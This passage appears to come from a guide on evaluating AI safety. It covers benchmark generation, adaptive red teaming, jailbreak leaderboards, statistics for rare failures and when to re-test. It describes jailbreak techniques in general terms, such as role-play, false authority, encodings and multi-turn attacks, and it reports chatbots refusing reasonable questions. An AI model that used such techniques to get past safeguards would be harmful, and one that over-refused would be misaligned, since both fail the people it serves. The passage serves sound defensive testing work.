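*Test generation* is meant to fill such gaps by producing new items or attacks in response to new models, defences or rules. A tester can start from a rule, such as a new ban on a type of fraud, and generate prompts that test compliance with it. A tester can also start from a particular system and search for inputs that make it fail. Results from generated tests are harder to compare than those from a fixed set.

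### From human adversaries to automated generation

On Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, people wrote examples that they hoped a current model would get wrong but another person would get right. The examples that fooled the model went into a new dataset, and the next round used a model trained on it. This kept the items difficult, but people had to spend time writing each one.

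A language model wrote the sentences in ToxiGen, a large set of harmless and subtly hateful sentences. According to *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, a toxicity classifier steered the model as it wrote each sentence towards text that such classifiers mislabel.

Later generators start from written policies. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, is updated by editing its rules and regenerating the items from the same templates. *AgenticEval* (2025) describes a group of LLM agents that turn legal text into test criteria, then write more questions about weaknesses in a system's earlier answers.

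### AIR-BENCH Live, from a new law to a score

In July 2026, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, described a successor to AIR-Bench 2024 that automates nearly the whole process:

1. A program searches 16 government and policy sources, including the US Congress's website and China's internet regulator. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts clauses that may describe a harm and translates them into English.
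2. A keyword filter removes administrative text, such as rules about committees. An LLM checks that each remaining clause describes something a tester could test for. The program then removes duplicates and holds the clauses for human review.
3. GPT-5.4-mini splits each clause into separate risks. An agent sorts them into a four-level tree of risk categories, starting from the broadest level, and proposes a new category if none fits. Another agent checks the proposals against the whole tree, and a person can review the outcome.
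4. GPT-5.4-mini writes eight prompts per category, each in the style of a randomly chosen persona. The larger GPT-5.4 criticises them and the smaller model rewrites them. A person can pick the best five, but otherwise the program keeps the first five.
5. The program creates a disguised version of each prompt by adding an appeal to authority. Another model translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and the critic checks that the meaning has survived.
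6. GPT-5.4-mini judges each system's responses. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0.

The update added 21 risk categories, bringing the total to 335. The new categories include the theft of a model's weights, autonomous cyberattacks and faked media in elections. They draw on 31 clauses from seven jurisdictions, and ten of those clauses come from one NIST document.

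Naphade and colleagues tested 14 models on 2,680 prompts, with one ordinary and one disguised prompt for each category in each of four languages. They also ran the models on the 2024 prompts with the same judge. The average score on English prompts was 0.06 lower with the new set than with the 2024 set. The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Change | Score on 2024 prompts | Score on new prompts |
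|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.19 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Mistral Large | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

### How much the new prompts revealed

Three models (Kimi K2 and two from DeepSeek) account for more than 60% of the net fall in the average. Five others moved by 0.03 or less, which could be chance, because a score near 0.6 on 670 English prompts has a standard error of up to 0.019. The data poorly fit Naphade and colleagues' claim that the drops were largest among the more compliant models. Kimi K2 had the fourth-highest safety score on the old prompts, and the score of Mistral Large, the most compliant model, fell only half as much as Kimi K2's.

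The new English prompts also cover the 21 categories that the old set lacked. If a model scored 0.65 on the other categories and zero on the new ones, its total would fall by 0.04. So the new categories can't explain a drop of 0.2, but they might explain part of the average drop.

A lower score may mean that a prompt is less harmful, not that it has exposed more dangerous behaviour. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft examined ten prompts that an earlier study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged only one a clear violation, seven borderline and two acceptable. In AIR-BENCH Live's category for automated decision-making, no model that answered the prompts scored above 0.21. Someone has to read those prompts to find out whether the models are all unsafe there or whether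 many of the prompts are requests that a model can reasonably answer.

The scores of 1.00 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came entirely from filters on the developers' APIs, which blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The scores are useful to a company that buys the model with its filter, but they don't measure how either model would respond if an attacker got past the filter. Both systems had already scored 1.00 on the old prompts.

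The filters may also block harmless requests, but Naphade and colleagues did not test for this. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark for national security and public safety, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one and scores the two kinds separately.

Another weakness is that one model family extracted the clauses, wrote and criticised the prompts, and judged the responses. If GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both fail to recognise a type of fraud, they may never write a prompt about it or flag a response that helps with it. Naphade and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one judge may have introduced bias. A second judge should therefore come from a different developer.

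Operators can also skip the human checks on the prompts. This makes frequent updates easier, but a model that misreads a clause may then write both the prompts and the judge's instructions for a duty that doesn't exist. The checks are worth keeping because a reviewer would have to read only 105 English prompts (five for each of 21 new categories) before the program disguises and translates them.

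AIR-BENCH Live keeps up with new rules better than with new attacks. Even with careful review, it will miss harms that no government has written about, and it disguises its prompts in only one way.

### Searching for a way past a particular defence

All of AIR-BENCH Live's prompts exist before the test begins. In *adaptive red teaming*, each attempt builds on the response to the previous one, so the test is a search for a weakness in a particular defence.

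This approach comes from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. The attack is limited only by the *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what the attacker can do. If the developer changes the defence, the attacker must account for the new version.

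Passing a fixed set of attacks is much weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding adaptive ones. Researchers developed the fixed attacks against older defences, so they may fail against a new defence even if a slightly adjusted attack would succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls testing against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" for this reason. Chatbot developers can also patch their models against the exact prompts that circulate online without fixing the underlying weakness.

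Developers who test their defences with adaptive attacks may still miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 published defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all 13, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Programs can now search for attacks on LLMs, as in the AskMax exercise, but a program that finds none may have missed one that a skilled person would find.

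The way testers combine results can also make a system look safer than it is. Three attacks might each defeat the safeguards on 30 of 100 harmful requests, with no overlap. Testers who reported only the best attack's success rate would give a figure of 30%, but an attacker who tried all three would succeed on 90 requests.

Cisco, which sells security products, compared single prompts with attacks over several turns on 15 commercial models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from about 18% to 73% against Gemini 3 Pro, and from a few per cent to nearly 25% against GPT-5.4. But all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted the longer attacks better than single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of any model, at about 8%. An attacker who can adapt could always use a single prompt instead,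 so the two tests must have differed in more than adaptation. Cisco's figures show that single-prompt scores can rank models wrongly, but they don't show how much adaptation alone adds to an attack's success.

### FAR.AI's Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, launched its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026. The leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get past a model's safeguards. Its method generates a very large number of attacks, but they do not adapt to the target. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*) excluded adaptive search from the first version because it would have cost too much to run across so many attacks and requests.

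The researchers collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources. The blocks include role-play, false claims of authority, encodings and fixed follow-up messages. Together, they can form more than 100 million attacks. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together.

The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on another 24, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They called an attack *universal* if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one area.

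| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be chance. The attacker's skill also made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Success rates by model and area had a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of attacks, so the expert mostly exploited the same weak areas more effectively. A less skilled attacker may therefore rank models correctly but greatly underestimate how easy they are to break.

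The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating a real attacker's budget. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, states that $58 was enough to find an attack on Grok that worked in every area. The technical report supports a weaker claim, because an attack has to be universal in only one area to count. Timm and colleagues also did not check whether the models' harmful instructions were accurate.

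Finding no successful attacks doesn't show that a model is secure. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share of all possible attacks that work could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence, which would be 300,000 out of 100 million combinations. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, Davies reports that the institute's testers got past the safeguards of every leading model they tried, although the time this took rose from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models.

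The automated judge also makes universal attacks harder to detect. In a comparison with human labels on 600 responses, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If its misses are spread evenly, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to reach the threshold, a measured success rate of 75%. In biology, where the judge missed 33% of successes, even an attack that always worked would have an average measured success rate of only 67%. The misses can't be completely even, because ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold in biology.

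Timm and colleagues say they may have missed some universal attacks, but argue that this doesn't change the ranking because the judge's error rates were similar across models. That is probably right for Grok and Gemini. There is less evidence for the Claude and GPT models, because the older versions in the labelled sample rarely produced successful attacks, so there were few for the judge to miss.

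### Comparing systems that faced different attacks

Timm and colleagues could rank the four models because each one faced the same 1,500 attacks. An adaptive attacker writes different prompts for each system, so a difference in results may come from the attacker. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) add in *Jailbreak Distillation* that small changes in an automated attacker's settings can greatly change its success rate.

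The number of attempts matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method, which was allowed 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival, which was allowed only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

A judge can also distort the comparison if it makes different mistakes on different systems. In an example from the same paper, an attack has a true success rate of 50% against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge gives more false alarms on one system and misses more successes on the other.

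When red teamers find a flaw, they prove it exists, which is often all the developer needs to fix it. If they find nothing, the system may be safe, or they may have lacked skill, time or luck.

Giving every system the same attack budget removes part of this problem. Gray Swan allows 15 attacks in its prompt injection test. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the failure rates range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

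Any such score should be quoted with the attack budget. If attempts are independent, a failure rate of 2.3% after 15 attacks could rise to about 14% after 100, and an attacker who learns from each attempt could succeed more often. A report could give the rate after 1, 15 and 100 attempts, along with the attacker's experience, tools and knowledge of the defence. Giving attackers equal budgets doesn't make them equally good at attacking every system.

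Testers can also log every successful attack and replay it on all the systems. Say a red team makes 500 attempts on each of two chatbots and finds 20 successful attacks on A and five on B. On these counts, A looks four times as vulnerable as B. When the team replays the attacks, 12 of the 20 that worked on A also work on B, and two of the five that worked on B also work on A, so B is more vulnerable than its count of five suggested.

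Adding up the results of all 25 attacks would still be unfair to A, because most of them were built to defeat it. The fairest comparison uses attacks that the team developed on other systems. Long conversations are harder to replay, because the attacker wrote the later messages in response to the original system's replies.

Zhang and colleagues built a fixed benchmark from attacks that worked on other models. They took 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and used them to run existing automated attacks against four small open models. They then selected the prompts that worked on the most models and tested that set on ten others. These prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool and 18.4% for HarmBench.

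When used to compare models, the most successful attacks clearly separated only 71.1% of the pairs, because a prompt that works on almost every model can't be used to tell which is safer. When the researchers instead chose the best prompts for each request in turn, the attack success rate fell to 73.3%, but the share of clearly separated pairs rose to 84.4%.

Gray Swan also turns attacks into fixed tests. It runs competitions among more than 23,000 human red-teamers to find new techniques for its benchmarks. Like any fixed set, these tests become less valid as models change. MLCommons built its jailbreak benchmark from publicly known attacks, so developers can prepare for those too. Each new batch of attacks therefore needs a version number and a link to the previous batch.

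The maintainers also have to decide which attacks matter most. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed rating each attack from 0 to 3 on the capability it unlocks, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the draft is open for comment until 21 December 2026 and that the group advises against relying on it before then.

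Selecting attacks that work on several models leaves out those that exploit a flaw in only one. A red team might find a phrase that makes a retailer's agent skip its refund check but has no effect on other companies' agents. That phrase would be useless in a public benchmark, but the retailer should run it, along with reworded versions, every time it updates the agent.

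## Deciding what to test, how much and when to test again

The retailer can replay one known attack within seconds of an update. A full benchmark or a new red-team exercise takes much longer, so a company with dozens of applications can't run every test after every change. It has to choose a method that fits the decision, run enough tests to support its claim, and know which changes make an old result useless.

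### Which method suits which decision

| | Fixed benchmark | Item selection | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability between systems | High within one version | High if the item ratings fit the systems | Low, unless every system faces the same attacks |
| Cost per run | Medium, because every item runs | Low, after an expensive calibration | High, especially with skilled people |
| Coverage of new threats | None until the next version | None until someone adds items | Best of the three, but limited by the attacker's skill and time |
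| Repeatability | High | Medium, because the items depend on earlier answers | Low, unless the tester saves the attacks |
| Resistance to training on the test | Low if public, better if hidden | Medium, because the best items appear often | High against memorising, lower against practice on known types of attack |
| What a pass permits one to say | "The failure rate on these items was below the limit" | "It ranks about here among similar systems" | "This attacker found no way in with this budget" |

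A company choosing from 20 models can use item selection to find the best four or five, since it needs only a rough ranking and a mistake near the cut-off does little harm. It can then run a full fixed benchmark on those. A developer comparing a new version with the previous one also needs a fixed benchmark.

A decision to release an application depends on how often it fails, not on how it compares with competitors. Measuring the failure rate requires a large fixed set of test items that resemble real use, which the deployer usually has to write. If strangers can reach the application or it can spend money, the deployer also needs test generation, because attackers won't stick to published prompts.

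Platforms can also reuse material from one method in another. A successful attack can become an item in a fixed set. Once enough systems have answered that item, a platform can estimate its difficulty and add it to a calibrated bank.

### How testers in Singapore chose their tests

In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, 16 testing firms examined applications from 17 organisations, including banks, hospitals and an airport, between March and May 2025. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), testers used standard benchmarks in only five of the 17 cases and red teaming in seven. Benchmarks were suitable for general risks such as toxic content, but couldn't show whether an answer agreed with a company's own documents. Most testers therefore needed test items specific to the application, and in 13 of the 17 cases they had trouble finding or producing them.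 Item selection isn't among the four methods the foundation lists.

The foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is evidence of which methods testers found practical, but not of which ones uncovered the most failures.

Changi General Hospital uses an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations. The testing firm Softserve evaluated it using past patient records, some of which needed new labels, and the hospital assigned a medical practitioner to the work. Softserve first compared the application's final recommendations with an expert's. It then added two tests, both run as ordinary code without an LLM judge. One compared the facts the application extracted from each report with the correct facts. The other applied the decision tree in the medical guidelines to those facts to determine which recommendation should follow.

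The expert also had to decide which errors mattered. A standard score for summaries may give every fact equal weight, but the wrong number of polyps in a colonoscopy report can make the whole summary unacceptable.

A multinational insurer's public chatbot gives road-safety advice from a document of about 200 pages. Its tester, Verify AI, could see only the chatbot's final answers. The AI Verify Foundation reports that Verify AI used 10,000 ordinary questions, 100,000 questions that went beyond the document and 50,000 adversarial prompts. An LLM judged most of the answers, and people checked its judgments. Many of the answers scored as errors were refusals of reasonable questions rather than false advice.

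The work took the insurer about eight hours and Verify AI about 38, including 20 on analysis. Paid models cost less than £1,000. But the insurer did not tell Verify AI which version of the model it was using, so Verify AI couldn't say which version its results applied to and would have had no way to notice if the insurer later replaced it.

CheckMate is a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that checks suspicious messages and claims. The testing firm Advai began with public benchmarks to get a quick impression of it, including 300 prompts from one benchmark and 100 from another. Advai then wrote 386 prompts by hand, some imitating scams or using doctored content. IMDA concludes that these handwritten prompts were essential for finding weaknesses specific to CheckMate.

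Most pilot testers used only a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours in total. Verify AI's much larger test took 46 hours, so the amount of human work depends little on the number of test cases. People spend their time working out what could go wrong, writing realistic cases and interpreting the results.

The Sandbox that followed the pilot has produced similar evidence. In 2026, the firm AIDX spent 40 working days testing a JobStreet feature that tells candidates how well they fit a job. This included 10 days on understanding the application and its inputs, 15 on building the test sets, and 10 on analysing the results and drafting the report. JobStreet's parent company spent four working days on the test. By May 2026, 30 applications in 14 sectors had gone through the pilot or the Sandbox, according to The Edge Singapore.

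### How many tests a rare failure needs

A few hundred test cases can reveal common failures but will usually miss rare ones. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table shows this chance and the highest failure rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, if every test passes.

| Independent tests | Chance of seeing the failure | Upper limit if every test passes |
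|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.06% |

Ten well-chosen items were enough to rank models on some safety benchmarks, but ten tests have only a 1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in one of every 1,000 conversations. If a retailer's chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month, that failure would occur about 100 times a month. A chatbot can rank first among its competitors and still fail this often, so a ranking based on a few items can't replace a large test.

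For large numbers of tests, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. If the retailer can accept no more than one serious failure a month in those 100,000 conversations, it would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is that low. When running that many tests is impractical, the retailer can limit the damage in another way, for example by having an employee approve every large refund.

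#### What independence assumes

The calculation assumes that each test is drawn independently and at random from real use, that the system does not change during testing, and that the judge detects every failure. If the judge misses one failure in five, the chance of catching the problem in 3,000 tests falls from 95% to 91%.

Generated prompts often break the first assumption. Fourtitude supplies customer-service chatbots, and its staff wrote 68 questions about sensitive subjects such as race and religion. AIDX used LLMs to turn them into 680 adversarial prompts, or about ten per question. If a chatbot handles one version of a question safely, it is more likely to handle the other nine safely too. A common correction is

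effective number of tests = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of prompts per question and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results. With an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the 680 prompts are worth about 124 independent ones. If all of them passed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 2.4% instead of 0.4%. Writing more questions would therefore help more than generating further versions of the same 68.

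For deliberate misuse, reporting how much effort an attack took is more useful than reporting how often ordinary users would find it by chance, because attackers aren't a random sample of users. A prompt that only one user in 1,000 would think of can also spread online in a day, and after that anyone can copy it.

#### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can find a failure with far fewer conversations if they know where failures are concentrated. Suppose 1% of the retailer's conversations are refund disputes, and its agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of those but nowhere else, so the mistake occurs in one in 1,000 conversations overall. A tester who samples all conversations at random needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake, but one who tests only refund disputes needs 29.

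If the tester guesses wrong and the failures are in delivery complaints, those 29 tests will miss them. It is therefore best to combine targeted tests of the most serious risks with a random sample of ordinary use.

The acceptable failure rate also depends on the harm a failure could cause. IMDA warns that an application with 99% accuracy can pass its threshold even when the 1% of cases it gets wrong are critical failures, and asks testers to read the failures before accepting a pass.

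### What it costs to test 40 applications

A hypothetical company has 40 applications and a suite of 5,000 test items, and each application's model changes seven times a year. Running the full suite after every change produces 40 × 5,000 × 7 = 1.4 million responses a year. If people check a random 2% of them, or 28,000 responses, at two minutes each, the work takes about 930 hours.

That is a little over half of one full-time job, but the work won't be spread evenly. If all 40 applications move to the same new model in one week, the reviewers will have about 133 hours of reading that week, more than three people working full time can finish.

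The figure also leaves out false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and people read every flagged response, they have to read about 28,000 more. Agent transcripts take longer than two minutes to read. At 20 minutes each, the original 2% sample would take about 9,300 hours.

The company could instead run a 200-item screening test after every model change and save the full suite for more important events. Suppose each application needs the full suite twice a year, and people read 20 responses from each screening test and 100 from each full run.

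| | Full suite every time | Screening every time, full suite twice a year |
|---|---|---|
| Responses a year | 1,400,000 | 456,000 |
| Responses that people read | 28,000 | 13,600 |
| Reading time | about 930 hours | about 450 hours |
| Chance that one run shows a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses | 99.3% | 18% for a screening test |

The number of responses falls by two thirds, but reading time falls by only half because a larger share of the responses is read. Reading 2% of a 200-item test would cover only four responses.

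The company loses sensitivity in exchange. Suppose an application normally fails 1% of items, and the company runs the full suite whenever a screening test shows five or more failures. This rule causes a false alarm about 5% of the time. If an update triples the failure rate to 3%, the screening test triggers the full suite about 72% of the time, compared with about 37% if the rate only doubles. The full suite would almost always reveal even the doubling, with about 100 failures instead of 50.

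A rare failure could also go unnoticed for months, until the next full run. To limit this risk, the company can run every item about severe harms after each update, in addition to the 200, and do a full run at least every six months. It can also keep half of the screening items fixed, for comparison with the previous version, and draw the other half at random each time. A random draw will usually work as well as an adaptive one, because item selection saves less in a test of this length.

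### Events that call for a new test

The table lists the main re-test triggers. The middle column is a minimum, and an application that could seriously hurt someone needs more.

| Event | Least re-test | Earlier evidence that the tester can keep |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Severe-harm items and a screening test, or the full suite if the result changes or the model is a new generation | Tests of unchanged parts, such as document search, and old responses for comparison |
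| New tool or data source | New items on what the tool or data makes possible, hidden instructions in the new data, and a screening test of old risks | Results on risks that the addition can't affect |
| Changed filter | Stored harmful and harmless prompts, sent through the whole application | Results for the model with the filter off |
| New use or group of users | A new list of risks, new items and a new decision on the threshold | Tests of single components |
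| Newly published attack | The attack and reworded versions, combined with the most harmful requests | Results for ordinary use |
| Incident | A reconstruction of the incident, new items like it and the full set for that risk | Results on other risks, unless the same test or judge missed the incident |
| Silent provider change | A repeat of the check that detected it, then the same tests as for a new model version | Results from before the last check that showed no change, as a record of the old system |

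IMDA groups the reasons for re-testing into scheduled reviews, user feedback and significant changes to the application. For a scheduled review, it suggests rerunning a small part of the original tests. When feedback reveals a gap, it advises testers to update the test items. After a significant change, such as a new feature, it advises repeating the same benchmarks to see whether safety has changed.

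Repeating the same benchmarks is right when only the model has changed, but a new feature, such as the ability to issue refunds, needs new test items as well as the old ones.

IMDA is stricter about the system prompt. Testers should rerun the full set after any adjustment, because an instruction that fixes one kind of failure can cause another. For example, telling the chatbot to refuse requests for personal data might also stop it from telling customers where their own parcels are. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the last of the four steps in IMDA's newer kit for agents is continuous monitoring and re-testing.

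### How the EU's Code of Practice handles updates

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a similar list of triggers. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", and doesn't cover applications such as the retailer's. Signing is voluntary, but if developers follow the Code, regulators presume that they comply with the corresponding parts of the EU's AI Act, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The European Commission can enforce those rules from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

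A developer that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has good reason to think that this explanation no longer holds, such as further training, access to new tools, a major change in how people use the model, a serious incident, or evidence that the original evaluations were unsound. If the developer plans the change itself, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

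Most of these reasons match the events in the table. The Code doesn't need to cover silent provider changes, because the signatory is the provider. But the table lacks one of the Code's triggers, the discovery that the test itself was faulty, which any operator's list should include. If the retailer learns that its judge has been missing a third of unsafe replies, the January result is no longer reliable, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

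According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a signatory must first report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity. It must then send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Signatories must also give users and companies that build on their models a way to report incidents to them. The retailer could use this channel if its agent caused an incident that seemed to come from the underlying model.

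Developers can write the same duties into their own safety frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code, has separate sections on monitoring after release, outside assessors and updates to model reports. It is written for a hypothetical developer, so it doesn't show what any company has promised. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares real developers' practices with the third draft of the Code rather than the final version.

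Even a developer that tests every new model thoroughly can't know that the retailer has connected a new database or started serving business customers, so the retailer has to watch for those triggers itself.

### What accreditation adds

A company without its own testers can hire an accredited firm. The first five firms accredited under Singapore's programme are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, all of which are also listed as testers in the pilot. According to AsiaOne, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said accreditation recognises specific testing skills and doesn't mean a firm can test every type of system. A company that wants an AI agent tested should therefore check that the firm's accreditation covers agents.

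The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that an assessment covers the agreed scope at the time of testing. It excludes later changes to the system, new risks and problems with connected third-party systems, and the customer remains responsible for accepting the remaining risks. The one-year term applies to the tester's accreditation, not to its test results. Hiring an accredited firm therefore doesn't reduce the re-testing the retailer has to do if it later changes its model.

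Accreditation also doesn't guarantee that two firms would reach the same result. Participants in the pilot asked for standards that would make matching results more likely. Singapore has since proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming that is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

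### What a report should state

A reader needs enough information to tell whether a result still applies to the system in front of them. A report should therefore give:

- the versions of the model, system prompt, filters, tools and documents, or a clear statement that the tester didn't know them;
- the dates of the test and the versions of the items, harness and judge;
- the conditions, including languages, types of user, whether filters were on, and the attackers' skill and number of attempts;
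- the number of tests and failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, the judge's error rates, and severe failures separately;
- the risks and uses that nobody tested;
- an expiry date, the events that end the result's validity earlier, and the person who watches for them.

A summary for the retailer's agent might read:

> We tested version 4.2 from 12 to 16 October 2026 with its normal filters on. It made no wrongful payment in 3,000 separate simulated conversations, modelled on a random sample of customer requests. With 95% confidence, the rate of wrongful payments for such requests is below one in 1,000. One experienced red-teamer tried 500 times to obtain a wrongful refund and failed each time. We did not test images, languages other than English or payments to suppliers. This result expires on 16 January 2027, or earlier if the model, instructions, tools, data sources, filters or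 users change, if an incident or a new attack affects refunds, or if we find a fault in the test.

The expiry date guards against changes nobody notices. The researchers who monitored model endpoints every hour suspected a change on about 15% of them in just over four months. A company that doesn't check for silent changes should be wary of relying on a result for a year. Three months may be reasonable for an agent that handles money, while a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours could go longer. IMDA likewise bases the frequency of reviews on how quickly the use changes, and recommends more frequent reviews where safety depends on recent information, as in clinical guidance.

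When a trigger occurs, the platform should mark the result as "awaiting re-test" and tell the people who relied on it. The label means that nobody knows yet whether the application would pass, not that it has failed. The company should decide beforehand what the application may do until the new tests are finished. The retailer could let its agent keep answering questions but send every refund to an employee.
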